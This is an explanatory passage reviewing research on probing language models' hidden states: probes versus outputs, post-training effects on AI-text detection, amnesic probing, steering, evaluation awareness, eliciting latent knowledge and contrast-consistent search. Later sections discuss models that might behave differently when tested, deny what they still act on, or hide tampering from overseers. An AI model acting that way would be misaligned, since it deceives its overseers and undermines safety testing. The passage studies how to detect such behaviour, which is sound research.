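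To find when the readout changes most, He and colleagues described its rows at 32 checkpoints as combinations of shared directions and measured how these directions grew, shrank and turned. In three Pythia models, the changes coincided most strongly between steps 512 and 1,600, or 0.4% to 1.1% of the way through training. The rows also became more orderly around this time. In Pythia-160M, probes on the rows alone could not recognise categories of words such as animals before training, but could recognise all 35 tested categories by step 1,000. OLMo-2-7B had a similar peak at 1% to 3% of its main pretraining, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

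The researchers also tested whether the speed at which the readout learns affects the gap. They trained four models with 31 million parameters on the same text in the same order. Three differed only in the readout's learning rate, which sets the size of its updates. These models used a quarter of the usual rate, the usual rate, and four times the usual rate. The fourth model reached the usual rate sooner, but this did not shift the readout's development. The researchers trained a probe to predict how common the next token would be and compared its predictions with the model's own. The slower the readout learned, the larger the early gap. The gap closed by step 2,048 in the slowest run and by step 1,024 in the others. After 0.27 billion tokens, the loss with the fast readout was 1.20 nats lower than with the usual rate, but the final losses of all runs were within 0.06 nats of each other.

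This is direct evidence that the readout's learning rate can affect when information reaches the output, at least in a very small model. The readout held about 42% of that model's weights, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B, and each setting was run only once. A faster-learning readout also changes what the other layers learn, so the experiment isolates the readout less cleanly than a swap does.

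Some gaps between probe accuracy and output accuracy remained at the end of pretraining. After prompts such as "The author that admires the senators", a probe on the fully trained Pythia-1B was 100% accurate, up from 56% on the untrained model, but the model preferred the correct verb only 79% of the time. Pythia-6.9B had an even larger final gap when comparing two numbers, but a probe on its untrained version already scored 86%, so this case is weak evidence of what the model had computed. For "herself" and "himself", the probe and the model's own readout improved together, with no early gap.

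### Human or AI?

After pretraining, developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example conversations. In later stages, they reward it for answers that people prefer or that score well on automatic checks. Laubrock compared six base models from four developers (4 to 12 billion parameters) with their post-trained versions. The task was to judge whether a human or an AI wrote a German text.

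The human texts were chat messages by students, articles from a local newspaper and summaries from textbooks, each with AI-written counterparts. Their authorship is known, and the models are unlikely to have seen the chats or newspaper articles. But the texts are confidential or under copyright, so other researchers cannot repeat these tests on the same material.

Laubrock asked every model for one word, "KI" (AI) or "Mensch" (human), and computed the margin between them, averaged over both orders of the options. The table gives the sensitivity d' for this margin, averaged over the six models, next to the median for linear probes and the result for a classifier that used only word frequencies:

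| Texts | Word frequencies | Probes | Base models' answers | Post-trained models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.73 | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| Newspaper segments | near the maximum (3.14) | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| Textbook summaries | near the maximum (3.73) | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

The probes separated the texts well, which shows that the hidden states still contained the information needed for a correct answer. But word frequencies separated the texts as well or better, so the probes don't show that the models had inferred who wrote the texts.

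When both versions of a model were given the same prompt, d' was lower after post-training in 14 of the 18 comparisons. The average change was −0.34, with a 95% interval from −0.56 to −0.11. Across three wordings of the prompt, the average change was −0.29, but d' fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 comparisons. This is good evidence that d' falls on average, but not that it falls for every model and type of text.

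Three of the base models have published checkpoints from each training stage, and most of their declines occurred during supervised fine-tuning. On the textbook summaries, d' fell from −0.12 to −0.50 in OLMo 2 and from 0.43 to −0.04 in Apertus 1.5, and it changed little in the later stages.

Some models had higher margins for human texts than for AI texts. After post-training, Qwen3 8B had a d' of −1.01 on the newspaper segments and Gemma 3 12B had −0.81 on the chats. A user would rarely notice these reversed rankings, because in 23 of the 36 combinations of model and corpus the model gave the same answer to over 95% of the texts. Several base models already had this offset toward one answer.

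Laubrock found that a probe trained on the newspaper segments also ranked the chats in the wrong order, with a d' of about −0.5, so the models' reversed rankings don't show that they detect AI text and then give the opposite answer. The same feature can mark AI text in a newspaper and human text in a chat. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, but the AI chat messages used more verbs than the human ones. A judge that applies the same idea of AI style to every text would do better than chance on some texts and worse on others.

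Labelled examples in the prompt corrected part of this. With 16 examples, d' rose reliably in 8 of 11 cases on the chats, but the post-trained version of a model still did worse than its base wherever Laubrock compared the two.

Larger models may fail in a different way. In a pilot test on the chat messages, Claude Opus 4.6 labelled as AI at most 14% of the messages it had written. Yet its confidence ratings separated AI from human messages with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt, so the problem was mainly that its threshold for labelling a message as AI was too high. The smallest commercial model, GPT-5.4-mini, had AUCs of only 0.20 to 0.34.

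Post-training also changed how strongly the prompt moved the margins. In one sentence of the prompt, Laubrock told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. If the stated share rises from 20% to 80%, an ideal judge's log-odds should rise by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = 2.77 nats for every text. The base models' margins rose by only 0.18 to 1.40 nats. In five of the six post-trained models, they rose by 3.67 to 10.93 nats, which is more than the change in the stated share justified. Part of this difference reflects scale, because the post-trained models' margins also varied more from text to text.

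### Combining two checkpoints

A base model and its post-trained version have the same architecture and started from the same weights, so researchers can combine parts of the two. Laubrock used two methods to locate the change.

Model stitching joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. For example, the prompt runs through the first 8 layers of the base model, and the fine-tuned model's remaining layers continue from the resulting hidden states.

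Activation patching replaces hidden states at selected positions. The researcher runs one checkpoint, the donor, on a prompt and saves its states after a certain layer. She then runs the other checkpoint on the same prompt up to that layer, overwrites its states at the selected positions with the donor's, and completes the run. If the answers resemble the donor's, the difference between the two checkpoints is present in those states.

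These are the results for Apertus and the textbook summaries, where the patches come after layer 16 of 32:

| Model | d' of the answers |
|---|---|
| Base | 0.43 |
| Fine-tuned | −0.04 |
| First 8 layers base, the rest fine-tuned | 0.59 |
| First 8 layers fine-tuned, the rest base | −0.50 |
| Fine-tuned, with the base model's states for the text | −0.11 |
| Fine-tuned, with the base model's states after the text | 0.41 |
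| Base, with the fine-tuned model's states for the text | 0.43 |
| Base, with the fine-tuned model's states after the text | −0.42 |

The early layers were enough to restore or destroy the base model's modest ability. By the middle of the network, the difference was in the states of the question and the answer cue that follow the text. Exchanging the states of the text there had almost no effect. Results for OLMo 2 were similar.

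But two of the hybrids did clearly worse than either original model. Mixing checkpoints can itself change the results, especially when a judgment is close to chance and small disturbances reorder the texts. In a control test on the truth of factual statements, where both checkpoints did much better than chance, the hybrids stayed close to the originals. Mixing is therefore not harmful in general, but the numbers here are only a rough guide to where the difference lies.

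The patches after layer 16 also don't measure the effect of the text's states in earlier layers, because later positions have already taken in information from the text by then and replacing its states doesn't remove that information. When Laubrock patched 12 different layers, the text's states accounted for between a fifth and two thirds of the difference in many of Apertus's lower layers. In OLMo 2, they had no effect at any layer.

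Moving probes between checkpoints gave a similar result. At the text positions, probes trained on the base model worked almost as well on the post-trained model, and vice versa. At the last position, these transferred probes lost 0.7 to 1.9 points of d' on average in the upper layers. In four of the six model families, even newly trained probes did worse there on at least one set of texts after post-training, so in these cases post-training had also made the information itself less available where the model forms its answer.

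### When post-training repairs the answers

Laubrock's second task uses public data, and here post-training mostly had the opposite effect. The models had to judge 748 pairs of negated statements, one true and one false, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Word frequencies should help less here, because the truth depends on whether a particular city is in a particular country.

Linear probes on all six base models reached the maximum d' of 4.54, which means that they ranked nearly every pair correctly. The answers varied much more:

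| Model | Base model's answers | Post-trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 3.46 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.97 | 4.54 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.54 | 3.80 |

Post-training fixed the answers in the four models that had handled negation badly. It left Qwen3's answers unchanged and made OLMo 3's slightly worse. The values for the Gemma base models are less reliable because those models gave the two answer words a combined probability of only about 20% to 25%.

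To see what the base models might have been responding to, Laubrock trained a probe on simple statements such as "The city of Bokaro is in India" and applied it to the negated ones. In the base versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus, the probe ranked the negated statements in the wrong order, with d' values of −1.28 and −1.43. The direction it had learned apparently reflected whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the word "not". The base models' answers may have followed this direction, although Laubrock did not check this statement by statement. After supervised fine-tuning, new probes trained the same way ranked the negated statements correctly, with d' values of 0.69 and 3.05.

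The result also suggests that fine-tuning changed the hidden states themselves as well as how the model uses them, and patching supports this. In OLMo 2, the base model recovered 82% of the improvement when it received the fine-tuned model's states for the statement alone, after layer 12, so its own upper layers could already use the better representation. The same held when the prompt gave the statement before the question, so fine-tuning had changed how the model represents a negated statement in general. In Apertus, the statement's states transferred at most 23% of the improvement, while the states after the statement transferred 96% at layer 10. In the two Gemma models, the statement's states transferred at most 19% and 45%. In all four models, the improvement was in the positions after the statement from about the middle of the network.

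Laubrock describes the overall pattern as a change in how models read out what they represent. This fits the authorship results for OLMo 2 well, but for negation in the same model, a large part of the change was in the representation.

### Training on 2,000 judgments

The training examples may explain why the same training improves one kind of judgment and harms another. Laubrock searched the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2 by keyword and found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true, but none to judge whether a text came from a human or an AI. That fits the results, but a keyword search can miss requests and can't show which examples caused the improvement.

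So Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 of its original conversations and added 1,994 judgments of German news articles. In one version, the labels said correctly whether a human or an AI had written the article. In another, they followed a stereotype that formal writing comes from an AI, and in a third they were random. A fourth version asked about the topic of the articles instead. The table gives the d' of the answers, averaged over three training runs per version:

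| Added judgments | New news articles | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |
| Stereotyped labels | 0.11 | −0.35 | 0.32 | −0.29 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Topic question | 0.04 | −0.19 | −0.03 | 0.04 |
| OLMo 2's official fine-tuning | −0.14 | −0.54 | −0.50 | 0.38 |

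After training on a small number of correct labels, the model's answers expressed information that they had not expressed before, even for text types and AI writers that were not in the added data. Random labels did not have this effect, so practice with the question format does not explain it. But the same correct labels made the model's judgments of chat messages worse than chance, although its information about the chats had hardly changed. A probe trained on the chats still reached a d' of 1.32, compared with 1.42 in the base model.

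Laubrock attributes this to the difference between news and chats. If the new training made the model's answers depend on the features that distinguish AI news from human news, those features would lead to wrong answers on chats. To test this, Laubrock trained a probe on the base model's hidden states for news and applied it unchanged to the 300 chat messages. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. A classifier that used only the words of the news articles also matched the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but less closely (0.32). After accounting for the probe's scores, this classifier explained almost nothing more about those answers.

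This is the study's strongest evidence that fine-tuning can connect an answer to information already in the base model, because the probe came from a model that had not yet seen the new labels. It also shows that a few examples from one kind of text can produce a reversed ranking on another.

The experiment does not show why OLMo 2's official post-training made its judgments of newspaper and textbook texts worse. The version without added judgments was trained on about 2% of the official conversations, which changed only a small set of added weights, and its results stayed close to the base model's. Finding the cause would require training on much more of the original data and removing parts of it, such as conversations in which the assistant talks about being an AI.

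## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A successful probe shows that information can be read from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. In the two-dimensional example, a probe with weights (1, 0) works just as well when the YES row is (0, 1), even though truth then has no effect on the margin. Testing whether the model uses the information requires intervening on the hidden state. Activation patching copies whole states from another run, whereas the methods below change only the part that a probe has identified.

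### Information that a task does not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on a task in which a chosen property could not help, then probed for that property. The networks turned each of two sentences into a vector and judged whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. For one training set, the researchers kept only pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose an answer. They trained comparison networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

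In one type of network, a probe predicted the tense of new sentences with 82.8% accuracy when the network was trained only on past-tense sentences and 82.9% when it was trained on mixed tenses. Guessing gives 50%. The results for singular and plural subjects and objects were similarly close. The probe's accuracy is therefore almost no evidence of whether the network needed the property.

Much of the information came from the word vectors, which an earlier system had produced. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, the probe's accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4% in a network trained on the full data. Training had done little to make the networks discard what the word vectors already contained.

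Language models are different because they train on all kinds of text, and nearly any property helps to predict some word in it. For them, the useful question is whether a property affects the particular answer under study.

### Removing a property

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tests whether a model uses a property by deleting that property from the hidden states. If the model then predicts words less accurately, it was probably using the property. The experiments used BERT, which learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides.

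The deletion starts with a linear probe for the property. If the probe has weights w, the new state is

h' = h − ((w · h) / ‖w‖²) w

After this step, w · h' is zero for every state, so the probe gives the same output for all of them. In the two-dimensional example, removing the direction (1, 0) turns both (1, 3) and (−1, 3) into (0, 3). With the YES row (0.5, 1), the margins change from 3.5 and 2.5 to 3, which shows that truth had a small influence on the output. With the row (0, 1), both margins are 3 before and after the removal.

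After the first probe's directions are removed from a real hidden state, a new probe can usually still predict the property from what is left. Elazar and colleagues fit another probe, remove its directions too, and repeat until accuracy is within one percentage point of always guessing the most common label. This procedure is called iterative nullspace projection. It can remove a large part of the state, since each round takes out one direction per label and BERT's states have only 768 dimensions.

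| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing as many random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
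| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly, a high figure because the model could see the word it had to predict in this test. Removing information about parts of speech lowered accuracy far more than removing random directions did. Removing information about phrase boundaries did not lower it, although a probe could read them well. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the drop in BERT's accuracy, though six properties are too few to establish much.

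Elazar and colleagues also masked the words, as in BERT's training, which lowered the original accuracy to about 57%. Removing information about where phrases end then lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions. The model may therefore make a little use of phrase boundaries in that setting. The intervention also acts only on the last layer, so the model could have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers without the test detecting it.

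Removing directions has side effects, so the table includes random directions for comparison. For grammatical relations, this comparison shows little, because deleting any 738 of the 768 dimensions ruins the predictions. The comparison also makes it somewhat too easy to conclude that the model uses a property. Directions that separate classes probably contain more of the variation between states than random ones do, so removing them could do more damage even if the model did not use the property.

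A probe's directions can also contain other properties that correlate with the intended one. To check this, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model as extra inputs and retrained its output layer. Word prediction recovered to 92.7% with the 45 parts of speech restored, but only to 73.8% with grammatical relations restored. Removing grammatical relations had evidently destroyed other useful information. A deletion can also be incomplete, because the procedure removes only what a linear probe can detect.

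### Steering along a probe's direction

Instead of deleting a property, researchers can add more of it. Steering replaces the hidden state h with

h' = h + αv

during a run, where v is a direction and α sets the strength and sign of the change. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) used this to close a gap between probes and answers. On questions that invite common misconceptions, probes on the internal activations of a LLaMA model were considerably more accurate than the answers it generated. The method uses labelled question-and-answer pairs to find attention heads, the parallel parts of an attention step, whose activations differ between true and false answers. It then shifts those activations in the direction of the true ones while the model writes. The models gave more truthful answers with the shift than without it.

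The direction affects the output, which is better evidence than probe accuracy alone that the model uses it. But this doesn't show that the model ordinarily uses the direction to decide its answers.

One reason is the size of the change. In the two-dimensional example with the YES row (0.5, 1), steering changes the answer for the false statement to NO only if it pushes the first coordinate from −1 to below −6. Every actual statement has a value of 1 or −1 on that coordinate, so the intervention succeeds with a state that the model never computes by itself.

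The direction may also contain something besides the property. A probe with weights (1, 0.5) and a threshold of 1.5 still classifies both statements correctly, because the second coordinate is the same for both. Steering by −2 along this direction lowers the margin by 2, but half of that drop comes from the second coordinate, which is unrelated to truth.

An intervention can also fail even when the model uses the information, because the change was too weak or in the wrong layer, or because the model holds the same information in several places. Removal and steering therefore complement each other. Removal tests whether the ordinary output depends on the direction, and steering tests whether shifting the hidden state along that direction can change the output.

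### Solvable and unsolvable problems

Models often invent a solution when a mathematical problem has none. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos, 2026) examines whether such a model fails to recognise that the problem is unsolvable, or recognises this but does not state it in its output. The study used 313 solvable problems and 1,102 variants made unsolvable by deleting necessary information or adding a contradiction. For example, when one variant required the two letters on a licence plate to be both different and the same, Llama 3.1 8B still calculated a number of possible plates.

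The researchers trained two linear probes on hidden states from the models' responses. The knowledge probe predicts whether the problem is solvable. The verbalization probe predicts whether the response treats it as solvable, as judged from the text by a larger language model. The knowledge probe classified the licence plate problem as unsolvable, and the verbalization probe correctly predicted that the response would treat it as solvable.

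| Model | AUC, knowledge | AUC, verbalization | Cosine between the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.655 | 0.844 | 0.255 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.790 | 0.831 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct | 0.824 | 0.850 | 0.647 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.814 | 0.884 | 0.380 |

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.02. The two probes' directions are therefore different but clearly related. As with Park and colleagues' two probes, some difference was unavoidable because the labels differ for every invented solution.

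Xiros and colleagues conclude that invented solutions mainly reflect a change in verbalization, with knowledge largely intact. They compared responses that declined to solve an unsolvable problem with responses that invented a solution, and the verbalization probe's scores differed more between the two groups than the knowledge probe's did. But the verbalization probe was trained on this distinction, while all of these problems had the same knowledge label.

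Their experiment with prompts has the same weakness. They added the sentence "It is highly likely that the problem is unsolvable" to the instructions. In Gemma, this changed the verbalization probe's prediction alone for 55.2% of unsolvable problems and the knowledge probe's alone for 8.4%. But they had trained the knowledge probe on responses to all the prompts, with labels that did not depend on the prompt. This taught it to ignore differences between prompts, so its stability is weak evidence that the model's own assessment was stable.

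Steering gives more direct evidence about use. In Qwen3 4B, pushing the states towards "unsolvable" made the model decline more problems, including ones it could solve. At high strengths, steering along the verbalization direction or a combination of both directions made it decline roughly 60% to 80% of the solvable problems, compared with 1% normally. Xiros and colleagues then steered only at tokens where the knowledge probe put the probability of "unsolvable" above 50%. The model declined many more unsolvable problems and few solvable ones. Because the researchers used their probe to choose when to steer, this result shows that an outside controller can use the information, but doesn't show that the model uses it without that help.

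In Gemma and Llama, the same interventions moved the probes' scores but did not change the share of problems the models declined, at any strength or in either direction. Gemma's knowledge probe was slightly more accurate than Qwen3 4B's, so probe accuracy did not predict whether steering would work. Something in these models must determine whether they decline a problem, yet steering along the verbalization direction had no effect, even though it predicted declining well. The verbalization probe may have been reading traces of a decision that the model had already made or was writing out.

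### Evaluation awareness

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) separately measures whether models internally distinguish tests from ordinary use, whether they mention being tested, and whether steering makes them mention it. Safety test results can be misleading if a model behaves differently during the test.

The researchers made 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user:" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". They averaged the differences between the hidden states of each pair to get a direction, then used it to separate prompts in an honesty benchmark from real users' conversations. In all six models, which had between 7 and 49 billion parameters, the AUC was above 0.7 at the best layer. At several other layers of the Olmo models, it was below 0.5. Benchmark prompts also differ from users'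 messages in topic and length, which the 16 pairs held constant, and these differences could have helped the direction separate them.

Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 responses per model to the benchmark prompts. Another language model rated each response from 0 (no sign that the model who wrote it was aware of a test) to 3 (the model adapted its behaviour strategically). At least 93.9% of every model's responses scored 0. Across prompts, the rank correlation between the probe's score and this rating was below 0.19 for every model.

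A low correlation was partly unavoidable, because nearly all of the ratings were the same. If a share p of the responses scores above 0, even a probe that ranked all of these first could reach a correlation of only about

√(3p(1 − p))

counting each response as one observation and ignoring differences between ratings above 0. That is 0.39 for Qwen3 32B, where the measured value was 0.188, and only 0.07 for Nemotron 49B. The better argument against a close connection is that random directions did about as well. They reached 0.134 in Qwen3 32B, and in four of the six models they had a higher correlation than the probe.

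Steering towards the evaluation side raised the average rating by about 1.5 points in Qwen3 8B, 0.7 in Olmo3 7B and 0.2 in Olmo3 32B. In Qwen3 32B, the results were irregular, and some settings produced empty responses. Steering towards ordinary use did not consistently lower the ratings, but they were already close to zero.

Adding the direction can therefore make some models write about being tested, even though its natural variation hardly predicts when they do. These findings are compatible because the direction comes from prompts that explicitly mention an evaluator, so adding enough of it may introduce the topic of evaluation into a response about something else. Heidari and colleagues measured only what the models wrote about testing, and they say their results do not settle whether the direction makes a model behave better during a test.

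### The part of a state that a model can put into words

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions that make a model more likely to output a given word, either next or later in the text. They studied Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool is the Jacobian lens. For each layer ℓ, it averages the effect of a small change in the hidden state on the final states at the same and later positions, over a thousand texts:

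J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J_ℓ gives one direction per token. Replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix turns the method into the logit lens. Only a few token directions are strongly active at a time, so the researchers approximate each hidden state by a combination of at most about 25 of them. They call the set of these combinations the J-space. The part of a hidden state in the J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance.

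Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think of a member of a category, such as a sport, and name it. They split the internal vector for each concept into the part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the vector's variance, and the rest. To replace the model's choice, they then swapped one part at a time with the matching part of another concept's vector. The new concept entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space part, and in 5% when they swapped the rest. The 5% disappeared when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space in later layers.

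The comparison somewhat favours the J-space part. The researchers scaled both changes to the same size, which enlarges the J-space part nearly four times relative to the other. The J-space is also, by construction, the set of directions that affect what the model says. Still, the result shows how a probe can read information that a model doesn't report. Over 90% of a concept's vector lies where changes rarely affect the report, but a probe can read it there as easily as anywhere else.

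Their most useful experiment on this question tested the same piece of information in several tasks. The model read a short passage in Spanish and then had to name its language, name a famous author who wrote in that language, continue the passage, or detect whether the language changed partway through. With the lens, the researchers found "Spanish" in the hidden states about equally often in every task. They then replaced the Spanish direction with the French one. The model now answered that the language was French and named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected an inserted French sentence. Across eight passages, the replacement changed the answers to the first two tasks on nearly every trial but had little effect on the other two.

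So the same information a probe reads can determine one output and have no effect on another. The model needs some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but must get this from elsewhere in the state. Researchers would have dismissed the direction if they had tested only continuation, and overestimated its role if they had only asked the model to name the language.

The J-space also contains intermediate steps that the model never writes. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider. Exchanging the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. For 90 such prompts, the researchers also built a separate probe for the unspoken step and, as before, divided its direction into a J-space part and a remainder. Exchanging the J-space part produced the new answer in 61% of cases, and exchanging the remainder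 produced it in 28%. When they exchanged the remainder but held the J-space at its original values, the rate fell to 6%.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, reports in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. He expects the lens to miss concepts that have no single token and to produce false positives. He thinks these errors matter more for interventions than for reading, because changing a hidden state along an imprecise direction also adds the error in that direction. On some of his prompts, swapping the final answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate step, which makes it harder to tell whether the model was reasoning through that step.

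### What counts as a representation or a belief

If a probe can read something from a model's state, that shows only that the model knows it in the weakest of the three senses people use. *Representation in large language models* describes a stricter test that the philosopher Harding proposed in 2023 for whether a pattern of activations represents a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, and the system must use that information to perform its task. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent the property, so that errors in the representation can explain failures in behaviour, just as correct representations explain successes. The paper accepts conditions similar to the first two but rejects the third, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves.

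*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) gives four criteria for judging whether an internal representation resembles a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Roughly, the representation should usually be right where the model has had a chance to learn the facts, treat logically related statements consistently, work the same way across subjects, and affect what the model does.

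In the solvability study, the hidden states of both Qwen3 4B and Gemma contain information about whether a problem is solvable, with AUCs of about 0.8. There is some evidence that Qwen3 4B uses this information, because steering along the knowledge direction changed how often it declined a problem. But nobody has shown that its ordinary refusals depend on that direction, which would require removing the direction. There is no evidence that Gemma uses the information.

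Accuracy is moderate in both models. Researchers could test coherence by checking whether the knowledge probe classifies two wordings of a problem the same way and changes its classification when the missing information is restored. Uniformity is also an open question, since the study covers only mathematics and Xiros and colleagues leave other subjects to future work. Researchers could test for misrepresentation by checking whether the model declines solvable problems more often when the knowledge probe wrongly scores them as unsolvable. The evidence therefore doesn't justify calling the probe's output the model's belief that a problem is unsolvable, especially for Gemma.

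The Spanish passages come closer to meeting Harding's criteria. Exchanging Spanish for French deliberately creates a misrepresentation, and the model then wrongly names Victor Hugo, as one would predict. But Harding ties use to a particular task, and the model still continued the passage correctly after the same exchange. By her criteria, the direction represents the passage's language when the model answers questions about it, but the experiment gives no reason to think it does when the model continues the text.

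## Can a probe read what a model has been trained to withhold?

The Spanish passages showed that a model's reports and its actions can depend on different parts of its hidden states. Training could therefore teach a model to deny something it still acts on. A probe might reveal that the denial is false, but such a probe is harder to build than the earlier ones. Researchers need correct labels to fit a supervised probe, so they have to train it on cases where they know the truth, and in those cases the model usually answers honestly. They then apply the probe to cases where the model's answers are false or missing. This works only if the probe transfers, and Laubrock's authorship probes showed that a transferred probe can even reverse its ranking.

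A small example shows what can go wrong. Let the first coordinate of a hidden state be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let the second be a if the model is about to call the statement true and −a if it is about to call it false. On honest examples the states are (1, a) and (−1, −a). If the researcher uses the difference between the two averages as her probe, its weights are proportional to (1, a), and it classifies every honest example correctly. A true statement that the model is about to deny has the state (1, −a), so its score is 1 − a²:

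| Size of a | Score of the denied true statement | Probe's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | true |
| 1 | 0 | undecided |
| 2 | −3 | false |

When a is large, the probe's output matches the model's lie. The honest examples don't reveal this problem because the model's answer is true in all of them.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu named the general problem "eliciting latent knowledge" in a 2021 report for the Alignment Research Center. In their main example, quoted in LessWrong's *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a model predicts what a set of cameras will show, and a planning program searches for actions that lead to good-looking footage. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras. The model may represent the tampering internally even though the footage it predicts looks fine, and the problem is to get the model to report what the footage doesn't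 show.

A predictor trained on people's labels of many scenes could learn to report either what happened or what a person watching the footage would believe. The two agree wherever people judge correctly. Where the footage fools people, the labels are wrong and fit the second better, so adding more labels from the same people doesn't help.

### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to avoid the problem by using no labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They expected few features of a hidden state besides truth to follow this rule.

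The method turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researchers run the model on both texts and record the hidden state at the last token of each. They then subtract the average "Yes" state from every "Yes" state and the average "No" state from every "No" state. Without this step, the clearest difference within each pair would be the answer word.

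A linear probe then assigns a probability to each text, p⁺ for the "Yes" version being true and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term, for consistency, is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always giving 0.5, so the second term, for confidence, requires at least one of the two to be close to zero.

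| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The probability of "yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 for the first row. However, a probe that calls every true statement false and every false one true can reach an equally low loss, so Burns and colleagues scored both interpretations on the test set and kept the better one. This uses a small amount of label information.

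The tests covered six models and ten sets of questions, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense problems. The averages leave out one model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten sets.

| Model | Own answers | Own answers, balanced | CCS | Supervised probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 60.1% | 64.3% | 62.1% | 79.8% |
| DeBERTa | 68.6% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 86.1% |
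| GPT-J | 53.2% | 56.0% | 61.7% | 78.1% |
| T5 | 55.4% | 58.8% | 71.5% | 84.6% |
| UnifiedQA | 76.8% | 80.4% | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Average | 62.8% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 83.7% |

Burns and colleagues balanced the answers by moving the threshold until the model gave each answer half the time, much as Villuri and colleagues did with the median margin. This alone closes about half of the 8.4-point gap between the original answers and CCS. Most of the remaining lead comes from T5, and without it CCS beats the balanced answers by only about 1.9 points.

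Burns and colleagues tried to induce false answers by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions, which a model might imitate. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. So CCS can work when a model's answers get worse, although a drop of about ten points in one model is a mild test.

### Banana, shed and Alice

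In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove that the loss cannot single out knowledge. For any division of questions into two groups, a probe has zero loss if it outputs p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for one group and the reverse for the other.

Suppose four film reviews end in a random word. Here are two probes, with p⁺ and p⁻ as the probabilities that the labels "positive" and "negative" are right:

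| Review | Random word | p⁺ and p⁻, sentiment probe | p⁺ and p⁻, word probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | banana | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
| Positive | shed | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Negative | banana | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.1 |
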